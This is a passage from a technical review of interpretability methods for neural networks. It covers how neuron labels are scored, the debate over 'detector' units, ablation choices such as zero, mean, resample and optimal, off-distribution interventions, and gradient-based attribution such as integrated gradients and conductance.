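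| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |

The failure of precision matters because researchers often evaluate labels by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the label fits. This measures only precision, at a very strict cut-off. Extra labels can never lower that score, because a top picture that shows a pet also shows an animal.

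Some studies mix top inputs with random ones, but this doesn't solve the problem. The correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues tested it on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept is in 1% of inputs and the check adds labels to another 1%, there is about a 78% chance that none of the 25 random inputs has an added label.

AUC fails the check with deleted labels when concepts are rare, as in the earlier zebra example. For an ideal neuron and a concept in 1% of inputs, deleting half of the labels lowers AUC by only 0.0025 but lowers IoU by 0.5. If the label is treated as the predictor, AUC fails the check with added labels instead.

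AUC is still in use. *Induction Meets Biology* assigns each neuron to the concept with the highest AUC and compares that score with the AUC for randomly chosen tokens. The comparison guards against chance matches, but not against labels that are too narrow.

A statistic can pass both checks and still be unreliable. Removing half of the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons in the last layer of one scene classifier. For neurons in hidden layers, Oikarinen and colleagues took the label with the highest IoU as correct, so results for those neurons aren't independent evidence that IoU finds the right label. Adding 1 to every activation ruined cosine similarity's ability to pick out correct labels, although it didn't otherwise change the neurons' behaviour.

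They also tested neurons whose function is known, mostly in final layers, to see whether correct labels scored higher than incorrect ones. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU, probably because correlation uses the whole range of activations and needs no cut-off. In the 10,000-input example, where the neuron's activations are 0 or 1, its correlation with the concept is 0.36.

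By this measure, the labels that automatic methods give to hidden neurons are often poor. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, evaluated five labelling methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers. They chose pictures from the whole range of activations and asked people which ones contained the concept. To save money, they favoured pictures likely to affect the result, then reweighted the answers to correct for this. The best method had an average correlation of only 0.19.

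Part of the problem is that human raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures contain a concept, raters with that error rate would wrongly label 1,287 pictures as containing it and correctly label 87. But even when a vision-language model did the rating, the best method averaged only 0.24 in one classifier and 0.30 in the other.

Rare concepts also make the statistics harder to estimate. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept present in 0.1% of inputs and a neuron active on 90% of those and on 5% of all inputs, which gives the neuron a precision of 1.8%. A sample of 10,000 inputs has only about ten examples of the concept, so estimates of recall and AUC were much less accurate than those of precision and IoU, which can use about 500 active inputs.

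### The dispute over object detectors

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) made one of the disputed claims in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They reported that some units in networks trained to classify scenes, such as bedrooms, detected objects, such as lamps. For each unit, they showed people the 60 images that activated it most, and called the unit a detector if more than 75% of the images shared an object.

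Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search, using a collection of images in which people had marked concepts pixel by pixel. The method has four steps:

1. Record the unit's feature map for every image, and find the cut-off that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels where the activation is above the cut-off.
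3. For each concept, compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels that people labelled, summed over the whole collection.
4. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is very low, since a unit with a precision and recall of 0.08 each would pass. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best examples reached an IoU of only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues (2020) describe a unit with an IoU of 0.09 as an airplane detector.

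These values are low partly because of the percentile cut-off. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit can mark only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct. This makes it hard to compare IoU between common and rare concepts. Comparisons between networks are safer, because the follow-up study *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

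There is also good evidence that the matches aren't accidental. The 2017 study replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. People also agreed with 71% of the method's labels for that layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. However, they saw only the most active regions, so this was again a test of precision.

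Gale and colleagues argued that "detector" is the wrong word for such units. One unit in AlexNet easily meets the 75% criterion for Monarch butterflies, which appear in 59 of the 60 images that activate it most, and it has a selectivity index of 0.92. But the roughly 720,000 images included 1,241 Monarchs, so a cut-off that admits only those 60 images gives a recall of 0.05. Lowering the cut-off to zero raises recall to 0.94, but the unit then counts as active on about 120,000 images and its precision is 0.01.

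They also looked for the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of Monarchs above it and the share of other images above it. The gap was 0.82, yet about 99% of the images above the cut-off showed something else, mostly because Monarchs were so rare. With equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, precision at the same cut-off would be at least 0.85. So the unit's activation carries a lot of information about Monarchs, but it isn't enough to pick them out of a large and varied collection.

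Gale and colleagues then tested units that the follow-up to Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. For each of three networks, the table gives one of the units with the highest IoU for buses. The last three columns follow from the counts Gale and colleagues report.

| Network | IoU on pixels | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Selectivity index | Precision, top 100 images | Recall, top 100 images | Precision, cut-off at zero |
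|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.004 |

On average, images of buses activate these units three to ten times as strongly as other images. At least 99% of bus images activate each unit, but so do 49% to 91% of the other images. None of the 100 images that activated the last unit most strongly was labeled as a bus. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because each photograph has only one label, and a response to a bus in the background of another picture counts as an error. But that seems unlikely to explain so many errors.

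Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a detector must be is partly a matter of definition. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some cut-off, the unit is active on most images of the object, and most images that activate it show the object. Precision and recall would then both exceed 0.5, which implies an IoU above 1/3. None of the bus units comes close to meeting this standard. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that they respond more to buses than to most other things.

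### Four criteria for face-selective units

A more recent comparison shows how much the choice of criterion still matters. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, studied a version of VGG-16 that had learned to recognize both faces and objects. They applied four established criteria for calling a unit face-selective:

- a selectivity index for faces above 0.3, which means a response about twice as strong to faces as to other images
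- a d′ above 0.65
- a significant preference for faces in a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of the activations (p < 0.001)
- a significant preference for faces over every other category in separate t-tests, after correction for multiple testing (p < 0.05)

When each position in a feature map counted as a separate unit, the selectivity index classed up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while no other criterion classed more than 3%. When each feature map was summarized with one number instead, d′ classed the most maps as face-selective, up to 35%. Averaging over positions gave fewer selective maps than taking the maximum.

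The criteria also gave different rankings of the most selective maps. In the last convolutional layer, d′ and the two significance tests ranked the maps similarly, but the selectivity index ranked them differently. Lado and Dobs compared these rankings with a ranking by how much removing each map harmed face recognition. The selectivity index matched it best, but the absolute value of their rank correlation was only 0.29.

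The choice of criterion made little difference for some purposes. Lado and Dobs trained a simple classifier to recognize 100 people from the activations of 96 maps chosen by each criterion, and its accuracy was about the same for all four sets. A group of maps can therefore contain plenty of information about faces whichever criterion is used to select them.

A unit that meets one of these criteria may still be a very poor detector. If its activations are normally distributed with equal variance for faces and other images, a d′ of 0.65 corresponds to an AUC of 0.68. With a cut-off halfway between the two means, the unit counts as active on 63% of faces and 37% of other images. If 1% of the images showed faces, its precision would be below 2%.

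## How much the output changes when a neuron is altered

Even a perfect detector, such as h₄, may contribute nothing to the output. Researchers can alter a neuron's activation in several ways to measure its contribution, and these can give very different results for the same neuron.

A published causal effect is normally an average over many inputs:

causal effect = average over inputs x of [M(x; do(hₜ = v)) − M(x)]

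The measured change in output depends on four choices: the replacement value v, the output measure M, the inputs averaged over and the token position t. Position matters in language models because a neuron has a separate activation at each token, and one can alter it at a single token or at all of them.

### Measures of the output

Five output measures are common:

- The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the network's answer changes.
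- The change in accuracy is the change in the share of correct answers.
- The change in loss shows how much less (or more) probability the network gives to the correct answer.
- The change in margin shows how far the correct answer's logit has moved relative to that of one named alternative.
- The KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible answers before the alteration, p, with those after it, q: KL = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]. It is 0 if nothing has changed and positive otherwise.

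Flip rate and accuracy are easy to confuse. Suppose an alteration turns 10% of a network's answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. The flip rate is at least 20%, but the accuracy stays the same.

Both measures also miss any change too small to alter an answer. Suppose a network has logits of 2 and 0 for two answers, and altering a neuron lowers the first logit to 1. The answer doesn't flip. But if the first answer is correct, the margin falls from 2 to 1, and the probability of that answer falls from 0.88 to 0.73, which raises the loss by 0.19. If the second answer is correct, the alteration lowers the loss by 0.81. The KL divergence is 0.07 in either case, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. It equals the average rise in loss if the first answer were correct 88% of the time, as the network originally predicted: 0.88 · 0.19 − 0.12 · 0.81 = 0.07.

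The margin covers only two answers, so it can stay the same while a third answer overtakes both.

Averaging can also hide a neuron's effect, because altering the neuron can raise the loss or margin on some inputs and lower it on others. If an alteration raises the margin by 3 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the average change is 0, the same as for a neuron that does nothing. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this, and so does averaging the KL divergence, which is never negative.

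### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Researchers most often replace a neuron's activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over some set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). In each case, the new activation carries no information about the current input.

The example network outputs "yes" when S = h₁ + h₂ + 2·h₃ is at least 3. Its margin is how far S is on the correct side of 3, which is S − 3 when c = 1 and 3 − S when c = 0. With no neuron altered, the margin is 1 on both inputs. The table shows the effect of each replacement.

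| Alteration | S when c = 0 | S when c = 1 | Flip rate | Average change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ set to zero | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1/2 |
| h₁ set to its mean, 1/2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | −1/2 |
| h₁ resampled | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| h₃ set to zero | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| h₃ set to its mean, 1, or resampled | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| h₄ set to anything | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

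Setting h₁ to zero changes no answers, because h₂ still supplies the point needed for a "yes". Replacing h₁ with its mean also changes no answers. Replacing it with its value on a random input can change the answer. If the random input has c = 1 and the current input has c = 0, the resampled value raises S to 3 and the answer becomes "yes". This happens in one of the four equally likely combinations of current and random input. All three replacements lower the average margin by the same amount, so the average margin alone does not distinguish them.

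The results are reversed for h₃. Setting it to zero makes a "yes" impossible and flips half of the answers, while the other two replacements do nothing because h₃ always has the same activation. Zeroing h₃ leaves the average margin unchanged, because the margin rises by 2 when c = 0, where the network becomes more firmly correct, and falls by 2 when c = 1, where the network is now wrong.

A little algebra explains the pattern. Suppose a neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ feeds into a sum with weight w. The average squared change in the sum is:

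- zero ablation: w²(μ² + σ²)
- mean ablation: w²σ²
- resample ablation: 2w²σ²

Zero ablation removes both the neuron's variation and its constant part, μ. Mean ablation removes only the variation. Resampling also keeps the constant part but replaces the variation with another input's, which makes the average squared change twice as large as under mean ablation.

Each replacement therefore answers a different question. Zeroing shows what the network would do without the neuron, so it suits someone who wants to delete the neuron to save memory. Mean ablation shows whether the network needs the neuron's activation to vary with the input. Resampling shows what happens when the neuron carries the wrong information. Patching from an input chosen to differ in only one fact shows how much of the network's response to that fact passes through the neuron.

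Zero is not inherently a neutral value, as we can see by rewriting the example network. If we subtract 1 from h₃, so that it is always 0, and add 2 to the output sum to compensate, every answer stays the same, but zeroing h₃ now has no effect. Mean ablation and resampling give the same results for both versions.

### The influence of a variable on a Boolean function

Mathematicians have long studied a relative of the flip rate, called influence, for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The influence of a variable is the probability that inverting that variable changes the output when all the variables are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Kahn, Kalai and Linial (1988) proved in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* that if a function of n variables equals 1 exactly half the time, some variable has an influence of at least a constant times (log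 n)/n, so the variables can't all have an influence of about 1/n when n is large.

With activations of 0 or 1, the example network's answer is the Boolean function

yes = h₃ AND (h₁ OR h₂)

Inverting h₃ changes the answer if h₁ or h₂ is 1. This is true for three of their four combinations, so the influence of h₃ is 3/4. Inverting h₁ changes the answer only if h₃ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so its influence is 1/4. By symmetry, the influence of h₂ is also 1/4.

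These figures treat all eight combinations of h₁, h₂ and h₃ as equally likely, but the network produces only two of them, (0, 0, 1) when c = 0 and (1, 1, 1) when c = 1. Starting from those two gives different results.

| Neuron | Influence, all combinations | Flip rate when inverted, actual inputs | Flip rate when resampled, actual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| h₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
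| h₃ | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| h₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Resampling h₁ has half the effect of inverting it because the random value matches the original half the time. The effect of resampling equals h₁'s influence only by coincidence.

h₃ has three times the influence of h₁. On actual inputs, however, inverting either neuron changes the same number of answers, and only resampling h₁ changes any. Influence describes the function that a network computes from its neurons' activations. It doesn't account for which activations occur together, and in a trained network many neurons are strongly correlated.

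### Twelve neurons that matter only when set to zero

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons in a language model that behave much like h₃. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, ten questions about capital cities. Each question had two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and the margin was the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other letter. Yavuz altered neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

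Yavuz set each neuron in two layers to zero and measured how much the margin fell, then selected 12 neurons: the six with the largest measured effects and the next six according to a gradient estimate. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27% (95% confidence interval 26% to 30%). Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect.

The group did well on other checks too:

- The effect of zeroing any subset of the 12 was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing its members one at a time.
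- When Yavuz rephrased the questions, the ranking of the subsets by effect hardly changed.
- The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after the two options had swapped places.
- On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%.

These neurons may help the model recall capitals, but Yavuz also replaced their activations with values from other capital questions.

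| Replacement for the 12 activations | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

This is because the activations hardly vary. Their typical size was 2.53 and their typical deviation from the mean was 0.12, so zeroing one of these neurons changes its activation about 20 times as much as mean ablation does. The model's margin depends on these neurons' constant contribution, but there is no sign that they carry information about the city or even about the correct letter.

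This result also depends on the inputs, which were all questions about capitals in the same format. A neuron that is constant across them might have a different activation on a poem or a piece of code, so it could carry information about the kind of task. Replacing its activation with its average over general text, rather than over capital questions, would test that.

The size of the effect also depends on how the output is measured. An answer flips only when the margin falls by more than 100%, so a count of flipped answers would not include a fall of 27%.

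Resampling can lower the margin about as much as zeroing does. Yavuz also used zero ablation to select neurons for two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing these groups of 12 neurons lowered the margin by a median of 131%. Replacing their values with values from a different question lowered it by 137%, so the neurons evidently carried something specific to the original question.

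### When zero and mean ablation agree

Other researchers have found that the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected sets of hundreds to thousands of MLP neurons for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They then removed each task's set and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Across the 180 combinations of model, removed set and tested task, the drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons. For smaller sets, containing only neurons that scored highly on at least 75% of a task's examples, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97.

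There were exceptions. With one selection method, zeroing a task's neurons in Llama 3.2 3B lowered accuracy on that task by 48% of its original value, beyond the reduction from removing random neurons. By the same measure, mean ablation lowered it by 39%. In the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 49% and 36%.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report similar agreement in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They selected the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for a task and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% on other tasks of the same type, such as other language tasks, and by 2.5% on tasks of a different type. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

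How researchers select neurons probably explains much of the contrast with Yavuz's capital questions. Li and Subramani, and Han and colleagues, scored each neuron by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on two versions of a prompt. A neuron with a constant activation scores zero, so this method can't select it. Yavuz searched for neurons that do damage when zeroed, which favours those with a large constant activation.

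The results in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation. The study examined coordinates of the residual stream instead of MLP neurons, and selected the 1% whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Zeroing these units lowered accuracy at telling such sentences apart by an average of 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for random units. Mean ablation also lowered accuracy more for the selected units than for random ones.

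*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers, uses zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results. But stable results don't show that zero is the right replacement value. Zeroing had a very consistent effect in Yavuz's experiment and still gave a misleading impression of what the neurons did.

### Optimal ablation

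Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that all three standard replacements exaggerate how much a model needs a component. They divide the damage into deletion, which is the loss of the component's information about the input, and spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement value itself. That value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may contradict what the rest of the model has computed. When resampling h₁ in the example network turns a "no" into a "yes", the harm comes from spoofing, since h₂ still carries all the information that h₁ did.

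To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss of M(x; do(h = a))

This loss compares the altered model's predictions with the original model's, not with the correct answers. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than a*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

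There is no formula for a*, so one has to search for it. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation data hasn't improved for 150 steps. This takes much more computation than using zero or the mean, and the result applies only to the inputs and the loss used in the search.

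Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other by supplying the recipient's name. For the median component, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the increase under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. By their reasoning, most of the increase under the three standard methods came from spoofing.

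They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from patching, in which they replaced only the names in the prompt with other names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the percentages may be quite different for single neurons.

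In the example network, replacing h₁ with any constant from 0 up to (but not including) 1 changes no answers, and neither does replacing h₃ with any constant from 0.5 up to 1.5. The optimal effect of each of the four neurons, measured in flipped answers, is therefore 0. For h₃, this correctly reflects that it carries no information, but it doesn't show that the network needs the 2 points h₃ supplies to answer "yes". For h₁ and h₂, the effect is 0 because they are redundant with each other, which would show up only if both were removed at once.

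### Activations that never occur naturally

An altered network may enter a state that no input would produce. Its behaviour there may say little about how it normally works.

This happens in the example network. In normal operation, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, and S is always 2 or 4. All the flips from resampling h₁ occur when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Each activation is normal on its own, but together they make S equal to 3.

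Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that combining neurons' activations from different inputs almost inevitably produces combinations that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, with coordinates measured from its centre. One input puts them at the right-hand edge, at (r, 0), and another at the top, at (0, r). Combining the first neuron's activation from the first input with the second neuron's activation from the second input gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only shape that avoids this problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because it contains every combination of individually normal values.

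Setting a neuron to a value outside its natural range can be harmless. For example, setting h₄ to 1,000 doesn't change the output, because h₄'s outgoing weight is 0. An alteration is dangerous when it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three neurons is active, and natural inputs never activate the third. They then took an input from class B and added the average difference between the two classes to its representation. The network assigned the result to class A, as a researcher would hope, but only because the third neuron had become active, so the experiment appeared to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

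Researchers can't easily tell whether this happens in real language models, because nobody knows in advance which mechanism is the right one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting extra pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushes the model outside its natural range. They then changed the residual stream at one token to try to make each model switch from a singular verb to a plural one, or from "he" to "she". They could see exactly which successes had depended on the planted pathways by switching those pathways off.

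On the pronoun task, checking that the altered activations looked similar to natural ones did not identify false successes, meaning those that depended on a planted pathway. Two measures of distance from natural activations had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying them. AUCs below 0.5 mean that the false successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream. They restricted every later MLP neuron to its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, this test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

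They also applied the test to models without planted pathways, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. In the modified models, the test had caught 80% to 94% of the false successes with out-of-range neurons, but no more than 2.6% of those with unnatural combinations. The near-zero rate in the unmodified models therefore rules out only false successes with out-of-range neurons.

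The result is also weaker evidence about ablating single neurons. Liu and Chen's standard interventions moved the residual stream towards its state on another real input, or along a direction in which real inputs differ, whereas zero ablation is not designed to keep activations close to natural ones.

Comparing the effects of patching at two positions can provide better evidence than only measuring how far the patched activations are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments on how Gemma 3 reports its confidence in an answer. Patching the residual stream at one token recovered 24% of the original confidence, while patching it at the next token recovered none. The patched activations were equally close to natural ones at both tokens, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference. A hidden pathway that starts at only one of the tokens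 could still explain it.

### The choice of token

Researchers often don't say at which token they altered a component, though this choice can affect the result more than anything else. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, studied this for features from sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. To measure a feature's effect, Noël removed its contribution at one token and computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the removal.

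Researchers usually measure a feature's effect at the token where the feature is most active. Noël instead measured each feature at up to six tokens. Differences between tokens for the same feature made up 67% of the variance in the measured effects, more than differences between features and between autoencoders combined. The token's position in the text and the feature's activation strength there explained only about 0.5% of the variation, so there was no simple way to correct for these differences.

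Measuring at the most active token also distorts comparisons between autoencoders, because a feature's most active token can differ from one autoencoder to another. Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, with small differences in the training settings. On average, any two had the same most active token for only 14% of features, compared with 3.5% expected by chance. When Noël measured the effects at each autoencoder's own tokens, 7.6% of the variance appeared to come from particular features having different effects in different autoencoders. At shared tokens, this fell to about zero. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%.

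The size of the alteration matters too, since removing a strong activation is a bigger change than removing a weak one. In one of Noël's comparisons, rarely active features had about 0.68 times the effect of a matched set from a random autoencoder. Dividing each effect by the size of the change to the residual stream raised the ratio to 1.69, which reverses the conclusion.

MLP neurons avoid part of this problem because a neuron's most active token depends only on the model and the text. Two researchers who use the same text will select the same token, though it may still be unrepresentative. Noël's 67% applies to autoencoder features and may not hold for neurons, but a single measurement at the most active token can't show how much a neuron's effect varies. Researchers can show this by altering the neuron at many tokens and reporting the spread of its effects.

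## Estimating a neuron's influence from gradients

Altering neurons one at a time takes one run of the network per neuron per input. Qwen2-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has about 250,000 MLP neurons, so testing each on 1,000 prompts would take about 250 million runs. Gradients let researchers estimate the effects of all the neurons at once, with a few runs per prompt. The estimates are good where the output changes roughly linearly with a neuron's activation, but they can be badly wrong elsewhere.

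### Activation times gradient

The gradient of an output measure M with respect to a neuron is the rate at which M changes as the neuron's activation changes. If the gradient is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises M by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts at the output and works back layer by layer, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron.

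A first-order Taylor approximation treats M as a straight line with this slope. If a neuron h has activation a and gradient g, the estimated effect of setting it to v is

M(x; do(h = v)) − M(x) ≈ (v − a) · g

For v = 0, this is −a · g, so zeroing the neuron should lower M by about a · g, its activation times its gradient. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, derived their attribution score this way and used it to look for neurons that help six language models answer questions about national cultures. They subtracted each neuron's score on the same prompts without the question, which contained only the answer options and instructions. Silencing the selected neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and left performance on general language tests largely unaffected.

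The same formula works for other replacement values. To estimate the effect of patching in the neuron's activation on a second input, a′, we use

attribution patching score = (a′ − a) · g

This takes a forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass. The gradient comes from the run that would receive the patch. Li and Subramani, for example, estimate the effect of patching original activations into a run on an altered prompt, so they compute the gradient on the altered prompt.

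In the example network, all four activations are 1 when c = 1, and the gradients of S are the output weights, 1, 1, 2 and 0. Activation times gradient is therefore 1 for h₁ and h₂, 2 for h₃ and 0 for h₄. These products equal the falls in S when we zero each neuron, because S is a weighted sum of the activations and is therefore linear in them. If we patch in the activations from c = 0, the estimated falls are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which are also exact.

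### Saturation and thresholds

The estimates don't work for the network's yes/no answer. The answer changes only when S crosses 3, and S is 4 when c = 1, so a tiny change to any neuron doesn't change the answer. The gradient is therefore 0 for all four neurons, and so is every estimate, even though zeroing h₃ turns the "yes" into a "no". So researchers can't estimate a flip rate directly from gradients, and need an output measure that changes smoothly, such as a logit, a margin or a probability.

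A smooth measure can have almost the same problem. Suppose the example network gave a probability instead of an answer:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(S − 3)))

At S = 4, this probability is 0.993 and its slope is only 0.033. Activation times gradient suggests that zeroing h₃ would lower the probability by 0.066, but doing so would reduce S to 2 and lower the probability by 0.987, about 15 times as much. In this situation, called saturation, the output depends heavily on the neuron but has levelled off near its current activation. Yamamoto and colleagues use the probability of the answer as M, so their scores are open to this error. Using logits avoids the saturation caused by converting them to probabilities, although earlier layers can still saturate.

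Activation times gradient can also overestimate a neuron's effect when its activation is just above a threshold. Suppose a neuron with activation 1.1 feeds into ReLU(h − 1), which gives an output of 0.1. The slope there is 1, so activation times gradient is 1.1. But zeroing the neuron lowers the output only from 0.1 to 0, because the output is 0 for any activation below 1.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

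Both errors arise because the slope at one point doesn't describe the whole range between the old activation and the new one. Integrated gradients use slopes from many points. The method starts with a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the actual input x. The score of input variable i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂M/∂xᵢ along the path)

The scores of all the variables add up to M(x) − M(x′), since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change.

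Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden neurons. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the total change that passes through a given neuron. One can compute it in four steps:

1. Divide the path from the baseline to the input into small steps.
2. At each step, compute the gradient of M with respect to the neuron.
3. Multiply it by the change in the neuron's activation during that step.
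4. Add up the products.

The original formula followed each input variable's contribution through the neuron separately, which was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that the formula gives the same result as integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which needs only standard gradient operations.

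The threshold example above is a corrected version of one in Dhamdhere and colleagues' paper. If the neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1.1 along the path, the gradient is 0 until the activation reaches 1, and then 1 for the last 0.1. The conductance is therefore 0.1, which is the neuron's full effect. In a saturation example, an activation h = 2x feeds into min(h, 1), and x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at the end is 0, so activation times gradient is 0. But during the first half of the path, the gradient is 1 and the activation rises by 1, so the conductance is 1, which is again the full effect.

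When c moves from 0 to 1 in the example network, h₁ and h₂ each have a conductance of 1 for S, while h₃ and h₄ have a conductance of 0. These add up to 2, which is how much S rises. The conductance of h₃ is 0 because the change in c does not change its activation. Activation times gradient gave h₃ a score of 2 because that method estimates the effect of setting its activation to zero.

Work on language models mostly uses two variants of conductance, which Arora and colleagues compare with the original. IG-inputs averages the gradient along the path, then multiplies it by the neuron's total change. This gives the same result as conductance if the activation changes at a steady rate. IG-activations moves the activation from one value to the other instead of moving the input. If only one neuron moves, this gives the exact effect of altering it, but each neuron then needs its own set of runs,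 so the method saves no compute. Moving many neurons together takes little compute, but the scores then divide the effect of the joint change among the neurons.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance and three other measures on an image classifier. For each of 100 images and each measure, they took the ten feature maps with the highest scores and removed them one at a time. The correlation between the score and the resulting drop in the logit was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. Internal influence averages the gradient along the path but ignores how much the activation changes. They point out that this test favours activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of removing a single feature map. The low correlation for activation alone shows that, at least among the most active feature maps, the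 strength of a response reveals little about its effect.

Conductance did better at finding groups of neurons. Removing feature maps chosen by conductance changed the classifier's answer after an average of 3.7 maps. In another test, Dhamdhere and colleagues used each measure to choose five feature maps, then trained a simple classifier on each set to tell five kinds of object apart. Average accuracy over four such tasks was 69% with conductance, 57% with activation times gradient and 47% with activation.

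### RelP

Integrated gradients need a backward pass for every point on the path. Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an image classifier's output back to the pixels. The procedure has three steps:

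1. Run the model on both inputs and record the activations.
2. Do a backward pass from the output measure, using a special rule for each nonlinear operation.
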